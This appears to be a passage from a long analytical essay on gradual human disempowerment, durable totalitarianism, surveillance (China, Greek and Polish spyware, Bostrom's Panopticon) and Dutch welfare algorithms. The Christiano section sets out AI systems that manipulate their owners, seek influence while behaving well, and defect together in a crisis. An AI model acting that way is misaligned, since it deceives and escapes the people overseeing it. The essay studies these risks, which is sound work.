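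Unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, this one needs no shock. Total output and ordinary people's incomes may grow throughout. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks although they may be better off than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment would not show up in economic growth figures or records of power cuts.

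### A state that no longer lives on wages

Taxation shows the mechanism most clearly. In an invented example, a government collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 from wages and 20 from companies. Decades later, AI does most of the work, the economy is much larger, and the government collects 200 units a year, 20 from wages and 180 from AI companies. In both periods, the largest company pays a third of all company tax, and the government can spend 5 units on a training programme that raises wages by a tenth.

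| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 80 | 20 |
| Tax from companies | 20 | 180 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 200 |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of workers strike for a year | 8% | 1% |
| Revenue lost if the largest company leaves | 7% | 30% |
| Net gain to the treasury from the training programme | +3 | −3 |

At first, a strike could hurt the budget slightly more than the largest company could by leaving. Later, the company's departure could hurt the budget thirty times as much as a strike could. The table understates the change, because a strike in the earlier period would also cut company profits.

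In the earlier period, even a government that cared nothing for its citizens would fund the training programme, because it costs 5 units and brings in 8 in tax. In the later period it brings in 2, so it survives only if officials value it for its own sake or voters insist on it. The same is true of much of what governments now spend on schools and public health.

Citizens may still be living well. The government could hand out 100 units a year as a basic income, as much as it once collected in total. But whereas it once profited from people's wages, it would now save money by cutting their basic income. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that many citizens might feel forced to become full-time activists, because the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to give their group more.

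*Gradual Disempowerment* draws on the closest real cases, rentier states, which live on oil or other natural resources instead of taxing their people. Many are autocracies. Norway is a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax. The comparison is therefore good evidence that citizens would lose one kind of bargaining power, but much weaker evidence that they would lose their votes. Nobody knows how well voting would protect people on its own, since every democracy so far has also depended on its citizens' work.

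### Christiano's earlier version

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He attributed it to machine learning being much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure. For example, a campaign can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but trial and error can't help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

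In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", the gap between such tasks widens as AI improves. Police forces reduce the number of reported crimes, at first by preventing crime and eventually by suppressing complaints. Investors own increasingly profitable companies and try to do good with the money, but their advisers manipulate them into falsely believing they have had an impact. For a while people notice these failures and choose better measures. Then correcting the measures becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning, and people automate that as well. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Because people do get richer for some time, even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone recognises that it is.

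The second half of his post describes a scenario that ends suddenly. Some AI systems learn to seek influence for themselves and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them fail or defect together, and people can't recover. This half is closer to Kasirzadeh's scenario.

Christiano considered these the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", which roughly means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think that even if every AI system faithfully served the company or ministry that ran it, competition among those organizations would still take influence away from people.

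### Would anyone stay in charge?

Tom Davidson's essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* mainly disputes that further claim. He argues that if people stop earning wages, the income from production will go to the owners of the machines, who are human. They can have AI invest on their behalf, and governments can tax any income that AI systems earn for themselves. Davidson agrees that this could leave most people with little influence, even without anyone setting out to seize power. But he cannot see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would also lose control, since they would have honest AI advisers to warn them and are few enough to strike a deal. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

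Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power without keeping real power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. That history looks more like a violent takeover followed by sensible surrenders than a slow drift. Parliament also wanted the power that the kings gave up, and gained it.

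Kulveit answers more directly that if a government's AI served the state as an institution, officials would gradually be reduced to approving its decisions. If it served one person, such as the president, the republic would have become a dictatorship, which other people would resist. Davidson asks why the officials would not foresee losing control and change the AI's instructions. Another co-author replies that they might foresee it and accept it anyway. A leader could knowingly choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let the AI take over afterwards, and rivals would then have to make similar bargains to keep up.

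Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned". Kulveit says the scenario could happen with AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well. He concedes that it could not happen if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Even with the weaker kind of alignment, Davidson considers the danger much smaller than that of power-seeking AI. He also doubts that partial alignment would last, because people could use millions of fairly well-aligned AI systems to improve alignment.

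Davidson has the stronger case about leaders. Kulveit and colleagues describe ways leaders might fail to coordinate, but they do not show that a few dozen well-advised people with so much to lose probably would fail. The two sides disagree much less about everyone else than their argument suggests, since Davidson accepts that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed.

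As a remedy for ordinary people, he suggests that the state could give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year. One co-author answered that savings are a poor substitute for the ability to work. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Property rights also depend on the state's willingness to enforce them, which might weaken for the reasons given in the tax example.

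The feedback between the economy, culture and the state does not settle whether people will lose influence. Davidson asks why the three would not keep each other healthy, given that they are in reasonable condition now, and Jedlička makes a similar complaint about missing restraints. One co-author replied only that the feedback could easily go the other way, which is true, but feedback amplifies whichever change comes first. If people keep their wealth, they may keep their political influence too. Kulveit's best reason for doubting this is that culture shapes what rich people want. As an example, he says that people in India and Pakistan with very little money run anonymous social media accounts that influence what some of the wealthiest Americans believe.

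### From lost influence to existential catastrophe

Whether a permanent loss of most human influence would be an existential catastrophe depends on what happens to people and on what the AI systems do with everything else.

Humans could go extinct if an AI economy competed with them for land and energy until they could no longer afford to live. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks humans would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long. Davidson replies that keeping everyone alive would be extremely cheap for such a rich civilisation, even if each person had up to eight children. A co-author agrees that the owners of the AI economy could easily afford it but suspects they would prefer something else, such as a new kind of AI that imitated humanity at its best. Duvenaud expects people to start calling the upkeep of a "legacy human" wasteful when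 the same resources could run perhaps millions of virtual beings.

These are possible motives, but extinction would require every owner to act on one of them. A single owner with secure property and some affection for humanity could prevent it. Extinction is therefore the least well supported step in the argument, unless one AI system or one group controls nearly everything.

The other possibility is that people survive in comfort with a tiny share of the world's resources. If they kept 1% for ever, in an economy ten thousand times the size of today's, and the population stayed the same, they would on average have a hundred times as much as people have now. But if value rises in proportion to resources, and the AI systems used the other 99% for nothing of value, humanity would still have lost 99% of what it could have achieved. That loss exceeds both of the thresholds Greaves thought reasonable,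 50% and 90%.

If the AI systems used that 99% well, the loss might be small or nonexistent. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which most people do not regret. Duvenaud uses the same example as a warning. As Robert Wiblin quotes him, the English aristocrats owned all the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Whether the comparison is reassuring depends on whether one thinks of the commoners or the aristocrats. It also leaves out an important difference, since an aristocrat's children could become engineers or bankers, whereas people could not join an economy that had no use for human work.

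In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. If alignment failed completely, he thought the loss would be close to 100%. These guesses are about misaligned AI, so they are roughly an upper limit on the loss in a world where AI systems serve human institutions fairly well.

The loss would also have to be permanent. Davidson would leave most of the work until the problem becomes visible, when people would understand it better and have AI to help them. That could work early on, but people would need strikes, votes and spending to recover their influence, and these are what they lose in this scenario, so they would become less able to repair the damage as it grew. If a small elite kept control instead, the result could still be an existential catastrophe, but only if its rule could last, which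 depends on surveillance and the durability of authoritarian governments.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Researchers can study how individuals use AI now, although nobody can observe a disempowered civilisation. The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

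The researchers count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, an AI that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot creates a severe potential for distorted beliefs.

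Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

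Some users had apparently come to harm already. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, such as by ending a relationship, and most still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users had done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a message that Claude wrote and later regretting it. Some said "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound, because few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

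The figures could also be too high. When the researchers checked the model's ratings, over 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases. Small errors can also distort estimates of rare events. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The study covers one company's product and does not compare the results with the advice people get from friends, search engines or horoscopes.

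In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different people may have been leaving feedback. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This is the study's clearest link to Christiano's scenario, because developers train on easily measured signals such as approval right after a conversation, while the effect on someone's life a year later is hard to measure.

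The link to institutions is much weaker. A programmer who uses Claude with sound judgement and then loses their job to it does not count as disempowered in this study, but is the typical case in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Software work, where AI could replace much paid labour, has some of the lowest rates in the data. The rates could fall to zero while people lost their economic influence, or rise sharply without any change in wages or elections.

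Sharma and colleagues suggest that if teams of people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and their output departs systematically from what people would have produced by themselves, then more and more important work will fail to reflect human values. This would matter to a whole society only if the departures pointed in a similar direction, since otherwise many of them would cancel out. Sharma and colleagues did not measure their direction, but they mention that some members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches. Researchers could look for a common direction in a legislature by comparing how members argue and vote before and after they start relying on the same model. They could also track how much of a government's revenue comes from wages, and how often its officials overrule an AI system's advice.

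## Mass surveillance and whether lost rights can become permanent

If a small elite used AI to take power from everyone else, its rule would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody could ever end it. The record so far is fairly reassuring on this point. The most repressive governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, but Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became far less murderous after Stalin and Mao died.

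In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the short lives of totalitarian regimes were inevitable or lucky. He uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human behaviour, with an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the media, the army and the economy. Ordinary authoritarian governments have less ambitious aims and, he notes, have often lasted a long time. If totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived, they would probably not count as a global catastrophic risk, but if they fell by accident, later rulers could learn from their mistakes.

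### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan argues that popular misery did not bring these regimes down. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Caplan thinks Hitler would have ruled until he died if he had followed their advice.

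The communist regimes' great weakness was succession. After Stalin, Khrushchev kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. After Mao, Deng Xiaoping let most Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and within a few years the Soviet Union had dissolved. In each case the change came from a senior party member who was no longer willing to do what it took to maintain the old system.

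Caplan argues that party leaders lost faith because richer and freer countries existed next door. The leaders saw more of the outside world than anyone else and could tell that people there lived better. A regime could keep its future leaders from making this comparison by cutting off contact, as Albania and North Korea did, but it would then stop learning from other countries. After a few generations, its neighbours might be strong enough to remove it at little risk to themselves.

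This dilemma would disappear if no free countries were left. A totalitarian world government could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no evidence that a better life was possible. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would be nearly as stable.

Surveillance plays a small part in Caplan's argument. He writes that better surveillance would make it easier to find dissidents but is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept a whole nation afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The danger to the regime was the official who hid his doubts until he reached the top. Caplan worries more about technologies that could stop such officials, such as brain scans and genetic tests for party members, or drugs that make people docile. He also worries about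 life extension, since a dictator who never died would not need a successor.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. Technology makes less difference. Cheap genetic screening for personality would lower his estimate to 3% if parents controlled it and raise it to 10% if governments regulated it extensively.

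These numbers are consistent only if he thinks a single world state has at most a 20% chance of forming, since a quarter of 20% is already 5%. The 5% is also an upper limit on his estimate for permanent totalitarianism, because it would include a regime that fell after twelve centuries, which would not meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe.

### How AI could solve the succession problem

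Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, would remove most of the weaknesses that Caplan described. A human successor may secretly be a reformer, but a computer can store a set of goals as data, keep many copies in different places and correct errors by comparing them. AI systems built to pursue those goals could check one another and restart any that drifted from a stored copy of the original. An institution run this way would not age, and its police and soldiers would not have private doubts.

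They conclude that an institution of this kind could competently pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is technically feasible and don't estimate how likely it is. The conditions are also demanding. Engineers would have to know how to make AI systems reliably pursue chosen goals, and the institution would need enough power to defend itself against everybody else, for instance because most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up. Advanced AI would therefore solve the problem of succession, but the essay largely assumes that foreign rivals are no longer a threat.

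Even people who take this possibility very seriously have found it hard to establish. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post about the shortcomings of its author's own series of essays on AI, names the prospect of societies that stay stable for billions of years as one of the series' weakest points. The post calls the series' treatment of this prospect "pretty hand-wavy" and could cite only some informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 essay makes a much fuller argument, but nobody can test it on a real institution.

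A regime wouldn't need AI that advanced to make silent sceptics less of a threat. Software that reads every message an official sends and compares it with years of earlier ones might detect some of the doubts Caplan imagined finding with brain scans. It would miss officials who never put their doubts into words. But reformers who dare not confide in anyone will struggle to find allies, and Gorbachev could not have changed much alone.

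### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether surveillance technology already helps governments keep control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with records of what local police bought and what the sellers later developed. The unrest data come from GDELT, a database of events compiled from news reports. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

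The study first found that police forces buy more facial-recognition AI after unrest, with most of the increase coming in the following quarter. These forces also bought more high-resolution cameras, then hired fewer officers and moved towards more skilled desk jobs, which suggests that they were using the software.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases work, because police buy the software where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how easily a crowd gathers but which police cannot control. They compared how much unrest followed favourable weather in places with more and less police AI, counting only AI acquired by the previous quarter. The same weather led to less unrest where the police had more AI.

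Places with a lot of police AI could differ in other ways, such as being richer. But AI that local governments bought for purposes other than public security did not have this effect, and neither did a history of unrest without the software. Both results make it more likely that the surveillance itself was responsible.

The study also describes a feedback loop between repression and innovation. Within two years of winning their first contract from a police force in a restive area, companies were producing 48.6% more software products, including some for commercial customers, and were three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore funded innovation, which could in turn make repression more effective at home and perhaps in the countries that bought the exports.

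But the evidence is narrower than the term "AI-tocracy" suggests. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their data include only unrest that reached the news, so if police got better at keeping protests out of the press, the data could show a decline even if there were just as many protests. The study follows local unrest over a few years in a country where the ruling party was already secure, so it cannot show how long the party will last.

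It also addresses a threat that Caplan thought totalitarian regimes had already dealt with. If he is right that the main danger to these regimes is leaders who lose faith, fewer protests in the provinces will do little to prolong them. This reasoning applies less well to ordinary authoritarian governments, and even less to elected leaders who are gradually dismantling a democracy. Such rulers usually can't rely on mass terror, so street protests may be one of the few things that can still stop them. Cameras are therefore more likely to have a lasting political effect in these countries than in a state like Stalin's.

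### How often democracies recover

Political scientists at V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy around the world, have counted how often declines in democracy reverse. They call a decline "autocratisation" and a recovery from it a "U-turn" or "democratic turnaround". *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a turnaround as a period of autocratisation that is closely followed by democratisation and inherently linked to it. A country that became a dictatorship and happened to democratise two generations later would therefore not count.

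Between 1900 and 2023, 46% of the declines that began in democracies ended in a U-turn. These reversals came on average within five years of the start of the decline, and most countries returned to roughly their earlier level of democracy. Over the past thirty years, democracy came back in 54% of the cases in which it had broken down completely, or 42% of all declines in democracies. V-Dem describes this kind of recovery as increasingly common, but the figures for all declines don't clearly support this, since 42% is slightly below the long-run 46%.

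The recoveries are often fragile. By one count, nearly 90% of the countries that have gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994 did not sustain their restored level of democracy for even five years. V-Dem's researchers had cited Zambia as a country that bounced back, but V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* uses it to show how fragile such recoveries can be.

This harms Zambians, but it is only weak evidence that oppression can become permanent, because a country that swings between freedom and repression every few years is not locked into either. The roughly half of declines that were not quickly reversed are more worrying for existential risk, because some of the governments in those cases have become very hard to remove.

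Recent figures are worse than the long-run averages. V-Dem reports that democracy was declining in nearly a quarter of the world's countries in 2025, and that six of the ten new cases were in Europe and North America, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only 18 countries were becoming more democratic. Ten of these, including all three newly identified cases, were recovering from an earlier decline. Freedom of expression was deteriorating in 44 countries, up from 7 in 2005, and improving in 11, down from 25. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for democratic global institutions, cites the same research in reporting that 74% of people now live in autocracies and 7% in liberal democracies.

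Brazil is one of the few large countries where democracy is recovering. But ICONnect's *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* also reports that the average person in the world now has about as much democracy as in 1978. More than forty years of progress have been lost, although people gained a great deal of freedom after 1978 from a similar starting point.

### Spyware in Greece and Poland

Greece and Poland, two of Kasirzadeh's precedents for a world of mass surveillance, show that a country can correct some of the damage and leave the rest. Both cases involved commercial spyware, which can secretly copy a phone's messages and turn on its microphone.

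Greece's national intelligence service tapped the phone of Nikos Androulakis in 2021, around the time he was running for the leadership of the opposition party PASOK. Somebody also tried to infect his phone with Predator spyware. He learned of the attempted infection in 2022, after technicians at the European Parliament, where he was a member, checked the phone. The head of the intelligence service and a senior aide to the prime minister soon resigned. The government called the wiretap legal but wrong, and denied using Predator.

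The Greek parliament then tightened the rules on wiretapping and made it a crime for private parties to use such spyware, but left state agencies a legal way to buy it. In 2024 a supreme court prosecutor found no evidence that any state body had used Predator. The criminal case went ahead against four private individuals on misdemeanour charges, and the question of who had chosen the targets remained unanswered.

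Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had hacked the phone of the Polish opposition politician Krzysztof Brejza 33 times in 2019 with Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program. He was running his party's national election campaign at the time. State television broadcast doctored versions of messages taken from the phone, and the governing party won the election. It lost its majority four years later, and in 2024 the new prosecutor general told parliament that the state had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022.

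Voters had removed the government responsible, a more thorough correction than any in Greece. But the 2019 election could not be rerun, and the Constitutional Tribunal, dominated by judges the previous majority had appointed, ruled the parliamentary inquiry into Pegasus unlawful. Important witnesses cited the ruling as a reason not to appear.

In both countries the decisive evidence came from technicians in Brussels and Toronto, whom the national government did not control. Caplan's argument about foreign countries applies here on a small scale. Foreign countries provide an example of a better life, and they can also have people who are able to inspect a phone and free to publish what they find. If every government used the same spyware and protected the others' secrets, Brejza might never have found out.

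### Can past recoveries predict future ones?

Most of the recoveries in the V-Dem data happened before any government could recognise faces in a crowd or search millions of private messages. The figures for the past thirty years are more relevant, and they show no collapse in the recovery rate. But cheap facial recognition has existed for only part of that period, and the averages combine governments that had it with governments that didn't. Researchers could learn more by comparing countries that are at the same stage of decline but have different amounts of surveillance equipment.

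Democratic declines that reverse tend to do so within a few years, while judges, journalists and opposition parties can still act. In *Democracy Report 2026*, an article in the University of Vienna's magazine Rudolphina, the political scientist Carolina Plescia stresses the importance of acting early, because reversal becomes much harder once institutions have been damaged. A government that uses surveillance to identify organisers in the first two years of a decline could therefore do more to prevent a recovery than one that buys the same equipment in the twentieth year.

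Surveillance could help a repressive regime last much longer without making revolt impossible. A regime with a 10% chance of ending in each decade has about a 35% chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a thousand years. If surveillance cut the chance of its ending to 1% per decade and kept it there, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

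The regime would have to hold its advantage through a thousand years of wars, succession struggles and new inventions, which is a lot to ask. Caplan reports an objection from some of Orwell's critics, who have a point. They say that photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise, contrary to what Orwell had expected. Caplan replies that the effect of future technology is hard to predict, but he still thinks it will probably provide what totalitarianism needs to be stable in the end. Even if he is right, later inventions would have to keep favouring the regime for the full thousand years.

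A worldwide dictatorship would also have to rule every country at once. If 200 countries each independently spent 90% of their history under a regime of this kind, the chance that all 200 would be under such a regime at any given moment would be less than one in a billion. Countries are not independent, since they copy each other's laws, buy each other's cameras and sometimes invade each other. But the calculation explains why Caplan's estimate is 250 times higher for a world with one country than for a world with as many as there are now. A loss of rights in many separate countries is much less likely to be permanent than the same loss under a single authority, even if it is just as bad for the people living through it.

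### Surveillance as a defence against sudden catastrophe

The most developed case for accepting near-total surveillance comes from the literature on sudden disasters. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

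His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or remove the materials from the world. Even if nearly everybody behaved well, a few people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have many different motives, with a few wanting mass destruction. Bostrom doesn't claim to know whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would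 be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Threats of punishment would not protect such a world, because some people can't be deterred. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of 8 billion. If 8,000 people each attempted one attack and the police stopped 99.9% of the attacks, about eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive losing eight cities, but not eight releases of a virus if each release could kill billions. The police would have to be almost perfect everywhere, which is why his proposal is so extreme and covers the whole world.

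Bostrom calls the proposal the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can speak to the wearer, or send a drone or a police unit. Encrypting messages does not hide them, because the cameras can see what people type and what is on their screens. He chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else people could use such a system.

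If the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, he calculates, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global GDP. It might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. The $140 is an assumption about falling prices, not an estimate of what a working system would cost. Staffing could be expensive too. If the AI raised one false alarm per person every hundred years, officers would have to deal with about 220,000 a day.

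Bostrom says that mass surveillance would be necessary if a particular kind of technology appeared, such as one that let a single person start a pandemic that killed billions. He declines to judge whether surveillance would be desirable overall, but people often remember the proposal as a recommendation, and a reader commenting on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics frequently misread him. He also argues that governments might have only days or hours between the discovery of such a technology and its first use, while the surveillance system would take many years to build. Anyone who accepted this would have to start building the system before knowing whether it was needed, so in practice the condition limits the proposal less than it seems to.

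Bostrom himself warns that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion and let a majority force its views on everyone else. He adds that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an experiment that could show people a better way to live. He uses the term "turnkey totalitarianism" for a surveillance system that governments build in advance but keep mostly switched off, and accepts that it would carry a risk even if nobody intended to switch it on fully.

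As a safeguard, he suggests designing the system so that it operates only with the consent of several independent bodies and shows officials only the information they legitimately need. He thinks clever cryptography could make such a system "somewhat resistant" to abuse, but doesn't say how likely this is to work. The Polish case gives some reason to doubt it, because the bodies that should have checked the use of Pegasus belonged to the same state as the people using it. A government that has already taken over the courts and the prosecution service can give several of the required consents itself.

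### Comparing two chances of permanent loss

Caplan made the main objection to this remedy eleven years before Bostrom published it. In his chapter, and again in a post on the economics site Econlib (2008), he warned that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could prepare the way for totalitarianism, which might be the greater threat. Bostrom's system would protect the world only if no country could opt out, and he writes that a state which refused because it valued privacy too highly would be a "delinquent member of the international community". On Caplan's account, having neighbours like this makes totalitarian officials lose faith.

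A world could thus lose its future in a sudden catastrophe, or survive and fall into permanent dictatorship. Surveillance would lower the first chance and raise the second. Let p be the chance of a sudden existential catastrophe without surveillance, and s the share of that danger which surveillance would remove. Let q₀ be the chance that a surviving world becomes permanently totalitarian without surveillance, and q₁ the same chance with it. The total chance of permanent loss without surveillance is

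p + (1 − p) × q₀

and with surveillance it is

(1 − s) × p + [1 − (1 − s) × p] × q₁

The system makes the world's future safer only if the second total is smaller.

As an illustration, Caplan's estimates give a q₀ of 0.1% and a q₁ of 25%, assuming that worldwide surveillance would require a single world government and that a thousand years of totalitarianism counts as permanent. If surveillance prevented every sudden catastrophe, it would be worth having only if the chance of such a catastrophe over the same period were above about 25%. If it prevented half of them, the chance would have to be above about 40%.

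Whether the danger is that large depends on the technology. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, the threat that best fits Bostrom's argument, at about one in thirty over the next century. If that rate continued for a thousand years, the total risk would be about 29%. On these figures, that would justify perfect surveillance but not surveillance that works half the time. The numbers are far too uncertain to settle the question, and Caplan was not estimating the effect of introducing surveillance. But they show that anyone who defends the system has to believe it would work extremely well, or that the risk of dictatorship is much smaller than Caplan thinks.

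Bostrom reasonably replies that refusing to build the system may not keep q₀ low, because frightened governments might quickly build something worse after the first few cities were destroyed. Suppose a carefully planned system carries a 5% risk of permanent totalitarianism and one built in a panic carries 20%. Planning ahead would then reduce the overall risk if the chance of a panic were above 25%, and increase it if the chance were lower. This assumes that the planned system would keep its safeguards in a panic, which is doubtful because a disaster would tempt governments to remove them first.

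The comparison also depends on what counts as a loss. Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Over a billion people could die, but humanity would probably recover from many disasters of that size. A person could consistently support a great deal of surveillance to prevent such a disaster, for the sake of the people it would kill. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term potential should be more reluctant, because humanity might recover from the disaster but not from a worldwide dictatorship.

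The choice is easier for narrower measures. Bostrom also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that nobody needs their own machine, and that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens could do more background checks. He warns that such steps would cover only some of the possible black balls and might not work for long. But they would reduce the danger from engineered pandemics while adding almost nothing to the risk of permanent dictatorship, since a government can't use a register of DNA orders to identify officials who have stopped believing in it.

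## Automated welfare enforcement in the Netherlands and Australia

In the 2010s, welfare agencies in the Netherlands and Australia used data they already held to demand money from large numbers of people who owed little or nothing. The aim was to save money and catch fraud, not to silence opponents. These cases show that a government can take away people's rights without filming them or hacking their phones. Both countries were stable democracies, yet it took years to stop the agencies.

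### How Dutch families came under suspicion

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for parents on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so parents sometimes have to return money. The tax authority runs the scheme, and in 2013 it began using a "risk classification model" to decide which applications to check.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked. Its developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect, and chose several dozen risk factors. Each factor was worth a number of points, which added up to an applicant's risk score. Applications with low scores went through automatically. Those with the highest scores went to an official, and the family's payments stopped during the review. The official had no information about why the score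 was high. The model was partly self-learning, so it could change how it scored people without a programmer specifying each change.

One risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since a foreign applicant would get a higher risk score than a Dutch applicant with an otherwise identical application.

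Officials also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), the tax authority should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for over 1.4 million people. DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports that the data protection regulator later fined the authority for keeping these records and using them to choose whom to investigate. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports a larger fine over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and says managers had told staff to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs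 of possible fraud.

A model built on past checks can also make officials' suspicions look like facts. Suppose Dutch and foreign parents each submit 1,000 applications, and 10% of each group's contain a mistake. If officials check 100 of the Dutch applications and 500 of the foreign ones, they will find about 10 mistakes by Dutch parents and 50 by foreign parents. Counting only the recorded mistakes makes it look as if foreign parents make five times as many, and a model trained on those records will direct officials to foreign parents again. It is unclear how much this affected the Dutch system's scores, but the developers' method allowed it.

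### Repayment without an explanation

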